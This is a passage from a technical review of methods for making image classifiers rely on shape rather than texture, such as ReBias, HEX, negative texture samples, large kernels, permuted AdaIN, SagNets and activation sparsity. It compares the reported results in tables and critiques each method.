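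Adding only the side classifier to the ResNet-50 did not increase shape answers. Texture answers fell by seven points, and wrong-class answers rose by the same amount. In this setting, gradient reversal made texture less useful without making shape more useful. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network on stylized images raised its shape-bias score from 21.4% to 34%. This suggests that the network already had usable shape features, but its last layer gave more weight to texture.

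Prototypes alone did not bring out those features either, since the network with only prototypes gave fewer shape answers than the ordinary ResNet-50. Anilkumar Girija and colleagues conclude that the two parts work best together. But their network without the side classifier is a copy saved after the first ten epochs, when the ResNet's weights had not yet changed. Besides adding the side classifier, they trained the full network's whole ResNet further on blurred, noisy and recoloured images. That training alone may explain some of the improvement, since Burgert and colleagues note that *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* found that augmentations such as blurring increase shape bias. Comparing the full network with a prototype network that had the same training but λ fixed at zero would show what gradient reversal adds.

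### Does ignoring blur and noise mean ignoring natural texture?

There is a reasonable argument that training a network to ignore blur also teaches it to ignore fine texture. If an image and its blurred copy produce the same features, those features cannot depend on detail that the blur removed, including fine texture. The network can still use coarse texture that survives the blur, such as broad stripes or large spots.

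The argument is weaker for the other alterations. A network can hide speckle noise by filtering it out and keeping the texture underneath, and it can hide colour changes by relying less on colour. In general, the side classifier only has to distinguish clean images from altered ones, not fur from lemon peel. A network that recognised fur equally well in clean, noisy and recoloured photographs would defeat the side classifier on these images while still relying on texture.

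Anilkumar Girija and colleagues also tested the networks on cue-conflict images with added speckle noise. At their 50% noise level, the ordinary ResNet-50's shape answers rose from 19.1% to 40.9%, probably because the noise covered the misleading texture, while the full prototype network reached 47.2%. At 75% noise, the prototype network reached 48.1%, compared with 34.9% for the ResNet-50 and 45.8% for the vision transformer. But the prototype network's training images included speckle noise among other alterations, so familiarity with noise may explain part of its lead. Testing with a kind of noise absent from training would have been better.

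A side classifier that predicted the class of the texture would target natural texture more directly. It would need images with texture labels, such as Li and colleagues' chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon, and so would require style transfer again. Another option is to train a second network that can use little except texture, and penalise the main network when its features depend on the second network's features.

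## Can a loss keep a classifier's features different from texture features?

A loss can push a network away from texture if training supplies an example of texture-based features to avoid. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReBias, which gets that example from a second network limited to small image patches. In the paper's ImageNet experiment, the main network is a ResNet-18 with a receptive field 435 pixels wide. The second is a BagNet-18, which replaces many 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels, so its receptive field is only 43 pixels wide.

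The companion learns the same classes as the main network but has to rely mostly on texture. ReBias trains the main network to classify correctly with features that are statistically independent of the companion's, meaning that knowing one set of features doesn't help predict the other. ReBias doesn't require anyone to list or label the textures, or to alter the training photographs.

### Measuring dependence with HSIC

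Removing the correlation between the two networks' features would not be enough to make them independent, as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) explain in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Suppose one feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and another is its square. Their correlation is zero, although the first completely determines the second.

ReBias therefore uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which also detects dependence of this kind. HSIC asks whether pairs of images that are similar to one network are also similar to the other. For a batch of *m* images, its simplest estimate is

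$$\text{HSIC}_0(f,g)=\frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde f_{ij}\,\tilde g_{ij} \qquad \tilde f_{ij}=k(f_i,f_j)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l}k(f_i,f_l)$$

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the main network's list of features for image *i*. The kernel *k* turns the distance between two lists into a similarity between 0 and 1, and the second term subtracts image *i*'s average similarity to the batch. The companion's values *g̃* are calculated the same way from its own features. With the bell-shaped kernels that ReBias uses, the exact HSIC is zero only when the two sets of features are independent. Training uses an estimate corrected for the error from small batches.

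An example with four pictures shows how HSIC works. The pictures are of a cat and a teapot, each shown once with a fur texture and once with a lemon-peel texture. Similarity is 1 for a pair of pictures that a network treats as alike and 0 for any other pair. The companion network groups the pictures by texture. If the main network also groups them by texture, all 16 products in the sum are +¼, and HSIC is 4/9, or about 0.44. If the main network groups them by shape, eight products are +¼ and eight are −¼, so HSIC is zero.

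Ordinary photographs rarely separate shape from texture like this. In a batch of two furry cats and two china teapots, grouping by shape gives the same result as grouping by texture. HSIC would be 0.44 whichever cue the main network used, so the loss would also penalize a network that relied only on shape.

### How the two networks train

The full objective is

$$\min_{f}\Big\{L(f)+\lambda\,\max_{g}\big(\text{HSIC}(f,g)-\lambda_g L(g)\big)\Big\}$$

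*L*(*f*) and *L*(*g*) are the two networks' classification losses, and Bahng and colleagues set both λ and λ<sub>g</sub> to 1. For each batch, training alternates between two updates:

1. It changes the main network *f* to lower its classification loss and its dependence on the companion.
2. It changes the companion *g* to lower its own classification loss and raise the dependence.

The second update stops the main network from just switching to a different texture, since the companion can learn that texture too. But the companion can't learn features that span the whole object, because its receptive field is too small. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the process as a chase in which the main network eventually escapes.

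A good companion has to meet two conditions. For recall, its type of network must be able to capture every form of the unwanted cue. For precision, it must capture nothing else, so that once an image's texture is known, the companion's output gives no further information about shape. A 43-pixel window probably fails both conditions to some extent, because it is too narrow for some large patterns and wide enough for an eye or the tip of a beak. Bahng and colleagues accept that real companions will be imperfect.

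For linear models they prove exactly what independence means. Let *f*(*x*) = *Ax* + *a* and *g*(*x*) = *Bx* + *b*, where the inputs follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The outputs are independent if and only if

$$A\,\Sigma\,B^{\top}=0$$

In other words, the input directions that affect *f* must be at right angles to those that affect *g*, after allowing for correlations between the inputs. Suppose there are two inputs, texture and shape, each with a variance of 1, and the companion uses only texture. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the main model must use only shape. If their correlation is 0.9, it must use shape − 0.9 × texture, the part of shape that texture cannot predict, which has only 19% of shape's variance. Strict independence can therefore also discard much of the shape information when the two cues usually agree.

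Bahng and colleagues have no equivalent theorem for neural networks. They show that, with the companion held fixed, lowering HSIC pushes the main network to separate images that the companion represents similarly and to bring together images that the companion represents differently.

### ReBias on nine ImageNet classes

Bahng and colleagues tested ReBias on 9-Class ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dogs, cats, birds, monkeys, turtles, fish and crabs. They thought using the full ImageNet would take too many resources.

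They needed texture labels to test whether a network depended on each class's usual texture. ImageNet has none, so they approximated the labels by clustering photographs. For each photograph, they measured how strongly pairs of channels in an early layer of VGG-16 respond together, which describes colours and edges but not their positions. They then used these measurements to group the photographs into nine clusters. One cluster contained mostly watery textures and was common among photographs of turtles, fish and birds.

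"Unbiased" accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each combination of cluster and class with more than ten photographs, so a rare combination, such as a crab on grass, counts as much as a common one. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard errors where Bahng and colleagues report them. The corrupted images come from ImageNet-C and are scored here by accuracy, so higher is better.

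| Training | Clean accuracy | Unbiased accuracy | ImageNet-A | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 90.8% ± 0.6 | 88.8% ± 0.6 | 24.9% ± 1.1 | 54.2% |
| BagNet-18 alone | 67.7% ± 0.3 | 65.9% ± 0.3 | 18.8% ± 1.1 | 31.7% |
| Ordinary and stylized images | 88.4% ± 0.5 | 86.6% ± 0.6 | 24.6% ± 1.4 | 61.1% |
| ReBias | 91.9% ± 1.7 | 90.5% ± 1.7 | 29.6% ± 1.6 | 57.5% |

ReBias had the best clean accuracy, but its lead of 1.1 points over ordinary training is smaller than its standard error. Its gain of 4.7 points on ImageNet-A is more convincing. Stylized training lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points, but it did not include the final round of training on ordinary photographs that removed this drop in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments. Stylized training was still the best method on corrupted images.

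The results give little evidence that ReBias reduced texture reliance. Unbiased accuracy was 2.0 points below clean accuracy for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 1.4 points below it for ReBias. For BagNet-18, which can use little except texture, the gap was only 1.8 points. The gap is probably not very sensitive to texture reliance, since it was nearly the same for BagNet-18 and the ordinary ResNet-18.

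A further analysis in the appendix supports the same conclusion. Dogs, cats, birds and monkeys each have a dominant texture cluster, unlike the other five classes. The ordinary network scored 90.6% on these four classes and 86.3% on the other five, while ReBias scored 94.8% and 90.4%. Bahng and colleagues present this as overcoming the bias, but accuracy rose about equally on both groups, so the gap between them barely changed, from 4.3 to 4.4 points. They did not run the cue-conflict test, which could have shown more directly whether ReBias used texture less.

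### What a second team could repeat

Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, tried to reproduce the results with Bahng and colleagues' code. They succeeded on Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit has its own background colour in nearly all the training images, while the colours in the unbiased test are random. The companion network has 1×1 kernels, so it can detect colour but not shape.

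| Training digits on their own colour | Ordinary, Bahng and colleagues | ReBias, Bahng and colleagues | Ordinary, Chakraborty and Das | ReBias, Chakraborty and Das |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 22.7% | 10.2% | 21.1% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 64.2% | 48.6% | 62.0% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 76.0% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| 95% | – | – | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| 90% | – | – | 98.1% | 97.9% |

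The two sets of ReBias results agree to within about two points. The ordinary network's results at 99.7% differ by 15 points, but they also varied widely between Bahng and colleagues' runs. In both sets of experiments, ReBias's advantage disappears once 1% of the training digits have an unusual colour. Chakraborty and Das added the two lowest settings, where ordinary training was slightly better than ReBias. Judging by BagNet-18's 67.7% accuracy, texture in real photographs is a much less reliable clue than these colours, so success on Biased MNIST may not carry over to photographs.

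Chakraborty and Das's ImageNet experiment failed. Their graphics card had 8 gigabytes of memory, so they had to cut the batch from 128 images to 16. With ReBias, the gradients grew out of control after the first epoch. Summing the gradients from eight small batches before each update did not help, nor did changing the optimiser or the kernel width.

Bahng and colleagues replied that HSIC needs large batches. The arithmetic supports this, since HSIC compares pairs of images, and a batch of 128 contains 8,128 pairs while eight separate batches of 16 contain only 960. The failed run therefore doesn't show that ReBias fails at its intended batch size, but the ImageNet result remains unconfirmed. The two set-ups may also have differed in other ways, since Chakraborty and Das's ordinary network scored 5.9% on ImageNet-A, compared with 24.9% in the original.

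### Subtracting a texture description

HEX, an earlier method, describes texture with a formula instead of a companion network. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) starts from the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a tool from the 1970s. The matrix counts how often a pixel of grey level *k* has a pixel of level *l* beside it. In a row of pixels with levels 3, 3, 7, 7, for example, the pairs (3, 3), (3, 7) and (7, 7) each occur once. With 16 grey levels, the matrix has 256 entries. It records how neighbouring pixels vary but not where those pixels are in the image, so it contains little information about outlines.

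Exact counting gives no gradient to train with, so HEX replaces it with adjustable thresholds. Wang and colleagues tested the resulting texture features on a mixture of four collections of digit images. A simple classifier using these features identified the collection 74% of the time (25% by guessing) and the digit only 16% of the time (10% by guessing). With features from an ordinary network layer, it identified the digit 45% of the time.

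HEX then removes from the class scores whatever the texture features can predict. For a batch of images, let *F*<sub>A</sub> hold the scores based on both ordinary and texture features, and *F*<sub>G</sub> the scores based on texture features alone, with one row per image and one column per class. The network trains on

$$F_L=\big(I-F_G(F_G^{\top}F_G)^{-1}F_G^{\top}\big)\,F_A$$

This is what remains of *F*<sub>A</sub> after a linear regression on *F*<sub>G</sub>. It is the same kind of subtraction as shape − 0.9 × texture in the linear example. At test time, the network uses only its ordinary features. The formula requires more images in a batch than there are classes, so the full ImageNet would require over 1,000 images per batch.

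An AlexNet trained with HEX on three of the four kinds of picture in PACS and tested on the fourth averaged 70.2% accuracy. Wang and colleagues compare this with the same 67.0% baseline as in the PAR experiment. But Xu and colleagues reran ordinary training and also got 70.2%, so HEX's apparent gain may come from a low baseline.

HEX can also lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy drops slightly on unaltered MNIST digits because the texture features contain some information about the digit, which HEX also removes. They found that accuracy sometimes fluctuated sharply during training. In Bahng and colleagues' experiments on Biased MNIST, HEX averaged 74.1% when the test colours matched those in training, while an ordinary network reached 100%. That test does not suit HEX well, because grey levels describe colour poorly.

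### Texture-only pictures as negative examples

A loss can also use pictures that keep an object's texture and destroy its shape. Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, add such pictures to contrastive learning, which trains a network without class labels. The usual method takes two altered copies of a photograph and trains the network to give them similar features, while giving other photographs different ones. Ge and colleagues add a texture-only version of the same photograph as another image to keep away from:

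$$L=-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z_p/\tau}+e^{\alpha\, z\cdot z_{t}/\tau}+\sum_n e^{z\cdot z_n/\tau}}$$

Here *z* holds the photograph's features, *z*<sub>p</sub> those of its other copy, *z*<sub>t</sub> those of the texture-only picture and *z*<sub>n</sub> those of other photographs. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to similarity, and a larger α penalises similarity to the texture-only picture more heavily.

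They make these pictures either by growing a continuous texture from two patches of the photograph or by tiling the frame with randomly chosen patches 16 to 72 pixels wide. Networks trained in the usual way produce fairly similar features for these pictures and the original. The average similarity was 0.35 for grown textures and 0.30 for tiled patches, compared with 0.94 for two copies of a photograph and almost zero for unrelated ones.

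Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, apply a similar idea to transformers trained with labels. They shuffle an image's patches, rotate each patch separately, or cover the centre with patches from the border. Transformers often recognise the resulting images, which people seldom can. A transformer trained only on shuffled images still reached 79.1% accuracy on ordinary photographs, five points below one trained normally, but it lost 17 points on the renditions in ImageNet-R.

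Qin and colleagues add a term for the scrambled images, weighted 0.5 to 1.5, to the usual cross-entropy loss. The uniform version trains the network to assign every class the same probability when an image is scrambled. The L2 version maximises the distance between the predicted probabilities for an image and those for its scrambled copy. The table shows both papers' results, again using accuracy for ImageNet-C.

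| Network and training data | Negative examples | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network, 100 classes | None | 77.9% | 43.1% | 32.9% |
| | Grown textures, α = 2 | 77.8% | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| | Tiled patches, α = 2 | 79.4% | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| | Tiled patches, α = 3 | 75.6% | 44.5% | 36.9% |
| ViT-B/16, 1,000 classes | None | 77.6% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| | Rotated patches, uniform | 78.2% | 52.4% | 21.4% |
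| | Rotated patches, L2 | 77.8% | 51.6% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | None | 84.4% | 67.2% | 38.7% |
| | Shuffled patches, L2 | 84.5% | 68.0% | 39.6% |

At moderate strength, none of these losses reduced clean accuracy noticeably, and most raised it a little. On all 1,000 classes, Ge and colleagues' tiled patches raised it from 67.6% to 67.9% in a single run. The transformer gained only about a point on unusual images, but it did so in almost all of Qin and colleagues' settings, including one they ran four times with very little variation. Larger batches do not explain the gains, since doubling the batch size in ordinary training lowered accuracy.

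Training on rotated patches with the uniform loss reduced texture reliance only slightly, raising the ViT-B/16's shape-bias score on cue-conflict images from 28.3% to 33.5%. Yet accuracy on the scrambled images dropped almost to chance. The network probably learned to detect scrambling, perhaps from the seams between patches, and spread its predictions across the classes only when it did, so it could still use texture in intact photographs. Ge and colleagues had the same concern about their tiled patches and varied the patch size to make seams a less useful clue.

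Training with the tiled patches also penalises reliance on colour, because the patches keep the photograph's colours as well as its texture. When Ge and colleagues removed the usual random colour changes from training, tiled patches raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 70.4% to 76.4%. Some of the benefit in their other experiments may therefore be unrelated to texture.

### Two regularisers from 2025

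Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, propose two simpler additions to the loss. The first compares a layer's response to its input *x* with its response to a blurred copy *x*′, which keeps only the low frequencies, or gradual changes across the image:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+0.2\sum_{\text{layers}}\text{MSE}\big(\text{Conv}(x),\,\text{Conv}(x')\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference, and the sum covers the first three convolutional layers of a ResNet-18. Like the blurred images used to train the prototype network, this loss is meant to make a network depend less on fine texture.

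The second addition is a contrastive loss that uses class labels. It pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. Ranabhat and colleagues expect this to favour shape because they consider shape more consistent than texture within a class. But the loss contains no texture-only example, and it doesn't prevent the network from grouping cats by their fur. Ranabhat and colleagues acknowledge that it might also reward other shortcuts, such as backgrounds.

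They trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 corruptions to the test images at five levels of severity.

| Test images | Ordinary | Frequency loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.82% | 84.23% | 86.19% |
| All corruptions | 68.33% | 68.60% | 69.13% |
| Noise | 51.53% | 49.62% | 51.13% |
| Blur | 70.89% | 72.82% | 71.74% |

The frequency loss trained the network to ignore blur. It raised accuracy on blurred images but lowered it on noisy images, and by 0.6 points on clean ones. The contrastive loss raised accuracy by 1.4 points on clean images and 0.8 points on corrupted ones. Both corruption gains are small, and Ranabhat and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs. Their ordinary network is about ten points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50s in other CIFAR-10 experiments, so the gains might disappear with stronger training.

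They did not measure shape bias, and a network may be able to lower the frequency loss without changing it. The network can shrink the squared difference by making the weights of these layers smaller, and the batch normalisation that follows in a ResNet largely cancels the change in scale. The penalty would then fall while the network kept using the same patterns.

Qin and colleagues' experiments suggest that a contrastive loss with labels can help without texture-only pictures. Adding this loss to a ViT-B/16 raised clean accuracy from 77.6% to 78.7%, and adding rotated patches to the loss raised accuracy further, to only 78.9%.

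### When texture is the right evidence

One objection to all these losses is that texture is often a valid clue. Ge and colleagues show this by varying the strength of their penalty, α. As α increased from 1 to 5, answers on cue-conflict images moved steadily from texture to shape, but clean accuracy peaked at α = 2. At α = 3, accuracy in naming a dog's breed had fallen from 72.9% to 67.6%, while accuracy in recognising it as a dog had barely changed, from 97.8% to 97.7%. Breeds can have similar outlines but different coats. Texture also matters more than shape for some classes, such as dishrags.

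Bahng and colleagues allow for this in their definitions, where they count a frog's skin pattern among the cues that properly identify a frog. They reply that their HSIC term is a soft penalty added to the classification loss, so the main network can keep a useful enough cue even if the companion network also captures it.

The penalty has to be soft, because full independence is incompatible with high accuracy. A main network that was always right could be independent of the companion only if the companion's accuracy were no better than chance, or 11% for nine equally common classes. The companion, BagNet-18, reaches 67.7%. But the classification loss rewards the use of any texture that predicts the class in the training photographs, whether valid or misleading. It therefore favors keeping the most predictive textures, including misleading ones that ReBias is meant to remove.

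ReBias's clean accuracy of 91.9% is consistent with the reply but does not test it well, because the nine classes are broad. Ge and colleagues found that losing texture information hardly affects a network's ability to recognize a dog but does reduce its ability to name the breed, which 9-Class ImageNet never requires.

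## Which changes to the network itself shift it from texture to shape?

A network's structure limits the cues it can use. BagNets use only small patches of an image, so they have to rely mostly on texture. Researchers have also changed networks to encourage the use of shape, without changing the training photographs or their labels. Some let each unit cover more of the image by using larger kernels or spacing out the positions that a layer reads. Others swap channel statistics between images during training, because these statistics carry much of an image's style. Still others limit how much detail passes through the network.

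The table compares each changed network with the baseline in the same paper.

| Change | Network | Clean test photographs | Clean accuracy | Effect on shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels up to 31×31 instead of 3×3 | RepLKNet | ImageNet | 82.1% → 83.1% | Higher shape-bias score |
| Dilated max-pooling | ResNeXt-50 | Dog breeds, 2,400 images | 71.5% → 58.7% | No shape-bias score |
| Permuted AdaIN | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 77.1% → 77.7% | Shape-bias score about the same |
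| SagNet | ResNet-18 | – | Not reported | Higher shape-bias score |
| Strongest activations only | ResNet-18 | Two sets of ten ImageNet classes | 87.8% → 89.4%, 81.3% → 83.4% | Higher accuracy on stylized images |
| Added discrete tokens | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 78.7% → 79.5% | Shape-bias score 42% → 62% |

Networks with large kernels, permuted AdaIN or discrete tokens kept their accuracy on clean images in tests on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The evidence for the other three changes comes from much smaller tests.

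### Larger kernels

*Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced RepLKNet, a CNN with kernels up to 31 positions wide. A CNN's effective receptive field grows in direct proportion to kernel width, but only with the square root of the number of layers.

Ding and colleagues checked this by measuring, on a logarithmic scale, how strongly each input pixel influences the centre of the last feature map. They then found the central area that held half of the total influence. This area covered 3.2% of the image for ResNet-101 and 3.9% for the deeper ResNet-152. It covered 30.2% for a RepLKNet with 13×13 kernels and 43.2% for one with kernels up to 31×31.

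Three design choices make such large kernels practical:

- Each large kernel works on a single channel, and 1×1 convolutions combine the channels. Going from 3×3 to 31×31 kernels therefore adds only about 10% more weights and 19% more computation.
- During training, a 5×5 kernel runs alongside each large one to capture small patterns. Afterwards, the two merge into one kernel.
- Shortcut connections let small details bypass the large kernels. In MobileNet V2, a smaller CNN, 13×13 kernels raised accuracy from 71.8% to 72.5% with shortcuts but lowered it from 68.7% to 54.0% without them.

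On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 82.1% with 3×3 kernels to 82.7% with 7×7, 83.0% with 13×13 and 83.1% with kernels up to 31×31. The four networks had the same layout and were each trained for 120 epochs, so kernel size probably explains the gain. Increasing the kernels beyond 13×13 added only 0.1 percentage points.

The evidence on shape is less clear. Ding and colleagues show the shape-bias scores only in a plot. Their main network, RepLKNet-31B, scored higher than Swin-B, a vision transformer that limits attention to small windows. The two networks have similar layouts and both reach 83.5% ImageNet accuracy on 224-pixel images. The version of RepLKNet with 3×3 kernels scored about the same as ResNet-152 on shape bias. Ding and colleagues conclude that shape bias depends more on the effective receptive field than on self-attention.

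The 3×3 version is the best network to compare with RepLKNet because it has the same layout. However, RepLKNet-31B was trained for 300 epochs, while the kernel-size comparison used 120. If the plotted 3×3 network came from that comparison, RepLKNet's longer training may explain some of the difference in shape bias.

Network size and training can affect shape bias as much as kernel size does. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) reports shape-bias scores of 14.3% for ResNet-18 and 19.7% for ResNet-152, two networks that differ mainly in depth. ResNeXt-101, which uses 3×3 kernels like the ResNets, scored 43.0%, higher than the 34.8% of a large ConvNeXt with 7×7 kernels. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* compares 32 ImageNet models that share the ResNet-50 architecture and finds that training on distorted textures is enough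 to produce a significant preference for shape.

### Wider windows with gaps

Dilation widens the area a layer covers, without adding weights, by spacing out the positions the layer reads. A 3×3 kernel with a dilation of 2 covers a 5×5 area but reads only nine of the 25 positions.

The gaps in a spread-out kernel can lower accuracy substantially. When Ding and colleagues gave MobileNet V2 full 9×9 kernels, its accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 57.2% for 3×3 kernels spread over the same area. For an area 13 positions wide, accuracy was 72.5% with full kernels and 51.2% with spread-out ones.

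*Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* applies dilation to max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small window. Max-pooling has no weights to learn, so the researchers could change its dilation in a pretrained ResNeXt-50 without retraining the convolutions. They raised it from 1 to 2 and trained only the final classification layer on each new dataset.

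They also propose a way to predict which datasets need a shape-biased network. It smooths the brightness of each image with a method that flattens weak texture and keeps strong edges, then measures how similar the result is to the original:

$$\text{L0-SSIM}=\text{average of }\;\text{SSIM}\big(Y,\;\text{smooth}(Y)\big)$$

*Y* is the image's brightness, and SSIM is a standard measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical images. A line drawing scores close to 1 because it has little texture to lose, while a photograph of fur scores lower.

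The researchers compared the ordinary ResNeXt-50 with their version and with an earlier network that was trained on ImageNet with a dilation of 3 in its 3×3 convolutions. The table gives average accuracy over five splits of each dataset.

| Dataset | L0-SSIM | Ordinary | Dilated convolutions | Dilated max-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 57.6% | 53.6% |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
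| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 75.1% | 69.2% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 45.0% | 58.7% |

The measure predicts the results for dilated convolutions fairly well, but not those for dilated max-pooling. The researchers recommend dilated max-pooling when L0-SSIM is above 0.8. On the four datasets that meet this condition, it helped on two and hurt on two, and the average effect was almost zero. The largest gain was 1.7 points on traffic signs, or about 16 images.

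L0-SSIM also measures how much fine detail the images contain, not which cue separates the classes. Photographs of cats and teapots would score low because of the fur, even though cats and teapots have very different outlines.

Dilated max-pooling widens the receptive field very little, although this widening is the proposed explanation for its effect. A standard ResNeXt-50 has one max-pooling layer, near the input, where neighbouring positions are two pixels apart. Widening its window from three positions to five adds only four pixels to the receptive field of every later unit, and the network's receptive field already covers hundreds. Dilation may instead work by disturbing fine detail before it reaches the frozen layers, which were trained on undilated input. That would explain the 12.8-point loss on dog breeds even if the network made no greater use of shape.

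The dog photographs come from ImageNet, so this drop is also the paper's best indication of the effect on clean accuracy. Dilated convolutions did even worse on them despite their ImageNet training, so a mismatch with frozen weights can't be the only problem with dilation.

### Swapping channel statistics

Stylized-ImageNet uses AdaIN to repaint images before training. The same operation can work inside a classifier, where it gives each channel of image *a* the mean and standard deviation of the matching channel of image *b*. Suppose each image has two channels, and each channel of *a* has four positions. If *b*'s first channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, AdaIN shifts and scales the four values in *a*'s first channel to match. If *b*'s second channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, the four values in *a*'s second channel take on that mean and standard deviation.

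| Channel of *a* | Values | Mean | Standard deviation | After a full swap | After a half swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 2 | 9, 9, 11, 11 | 5.5, 5.5, 8.5, 8.5 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 2, 8, 2, 8 | 1.5, 5.5, 1.5, 5.5 |

The first channel still rises from left to right, as it would at an edge, and the second still alternates, like a striped texture, though its stripes are now stronger. The swap changes each channel's overall level and contrast but not its local pattern. It can still hide some texture information, since the mean of a channel that responds to fur shows roughly how much fur the image contains.

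*Permuted AdaIN* (Nuriel, Benaim and Wolf, 2020) swaps the mean and standard deviation of each channel's activations between images in the same training batch. After each convolution, with probability *p*, every image takes these statistics from another image chosen by shuffling the batch. Each image keeps its own label, and nothing is swapped at test time. With the recommended *p* of 0.01 and about 50 convolutions in a ResNet-50, roughly four in ten batches go through at least one swap.

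Nuriel and colleagues' method raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by 0.6 points for ResNet-50, 0.7 for ResNet-101 and 0.8 for ResNet-152. The method adds no weights, and each network trained for the same 300 epochs as its baseline, so neither size nor training length explains the gains.

ResNet-50's corruption error fell from 76.7 to 72.8, but this comparison is less certain. Geirhos and colleagues reported the same 76.7 for a ResNet-50 with 76.1% clean accuracy, so the figure may come from their network rather than from Nuriel and colleagues' stronger baseline.

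Permuted AdaIN did not make ResNet-50 rely less on texture. Its shape-bias score at *p* = 0.01 was about the same as without swapping, and larger values of *p* lowered both the score and clean accuracy. A simple classifier trained on the network's features also recognised textures best at *p* = 0.01. Nuriel and colleagues accept this result and argue that whole-image statistics differ from texture, which is local. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch still rose from 24.5% to 26.0%, so the network became somewhat better at recognising shape without coming to prefer it over texture.

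The gain may come partly from general regularisation. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, applying the swap in every block raised accuracy from 76.1% to 77.8%. Applying it only in the last two blocks raised accuracy to 78.1%, while applying it in the three blocks before the last raised accuracy only to 76.4%. Earlier layers respond to finer patterns, so swapping there should have helped more if the benefit came from hiding fine texture.

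### A side network that sees only style

Style-agnostic networks, or SagNets, combine swapping with a side classifier. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Domain Gap by Reducing Style Bias*, divide a CNN after one of its early or middle stages and add a copy of the later stages. Training then has two parts:

1. The original later stages receive image *a* with a random mixture of its own statistics and those of another image *b*. They learn to name the class of *a*. The last column of the AdaIN example shows an equal mixture.
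2. The copy receives the spatial pattern of *b* with the statistics of *a*, and it also learns to name the class of *a*. It can succeed only if the statistics reveal the class. The early stages learn to prevent this by making the copy give every class the same probability.

This resembles gradient reversal, but Nam and colleagues found it more stable. They discard the copy after training, so the final network has the same size and speed as an ordinary one.

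Nam and colleagues measured shape bias with ResNet-18s trained on about 214,000 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories. On cue-conflict images, SagNets gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers than the baseline. Their shape-bias score rose with the weight given to the second part of training. They plot these results but do not report accuracy on ordinary photographs from the 16 categories or from full ImageNet.

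Their main accuracy results come from PACS, where they trained ResNet-18s on three kinds of picture and tested them on the fourth.

| Training | Photographs | Art | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.4% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 68.4% | 79.3% |
| Mixed statistics only | 95.1% | 82.9% | 76.7% | 74.7% | 82.4% |
| Style copy only | 95.4% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 73.3% | 81.2% |
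| Both | 95.5% | 83.6% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 83.3% |

Both parts helped, especially on sketches, and accuracy on photographs barely changed. But the photographs were easy even for the ordinary network, because PACS has only seven categories and the networks started from ImageNet weights. Average accuracy peaked at a moderate weight for the style copy, although the shape-bias score kept rising at higher weights.

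Better accuracy on PACS doesn't necessarily mean more shape bias. Permuted AdaIN raised average PACS accuracy from 79.7% to 82.5% with the same kind of network, but left the shape-bias score on ImageNet almost unchanged.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, take their idea from the brain, where only a few neurons respond strongly to any given picture. (They are not the Li and colleagues who split the label.) Their Top-K operation compares all positions within a channel, keeps the activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Keeping 20% of a 28×28 map, for example, leaves about 157 of its 784 activations. Unlike InfoDrop, which removes repetitive patches at random during training, Top-K always removes the weak activations, including during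 testing.

The proposed explanation is that strong activations carry structure and weak ones carry texture. To test it, Li and colleagues generated images that matched different parts of VGG-16's activations. Images that matched the strong activations showed the layout of a scene, while those that matched the weak ones showed mostly local texture. Top-K may also limit widespread textures because no channel can respond over more than a fixed share of the image.

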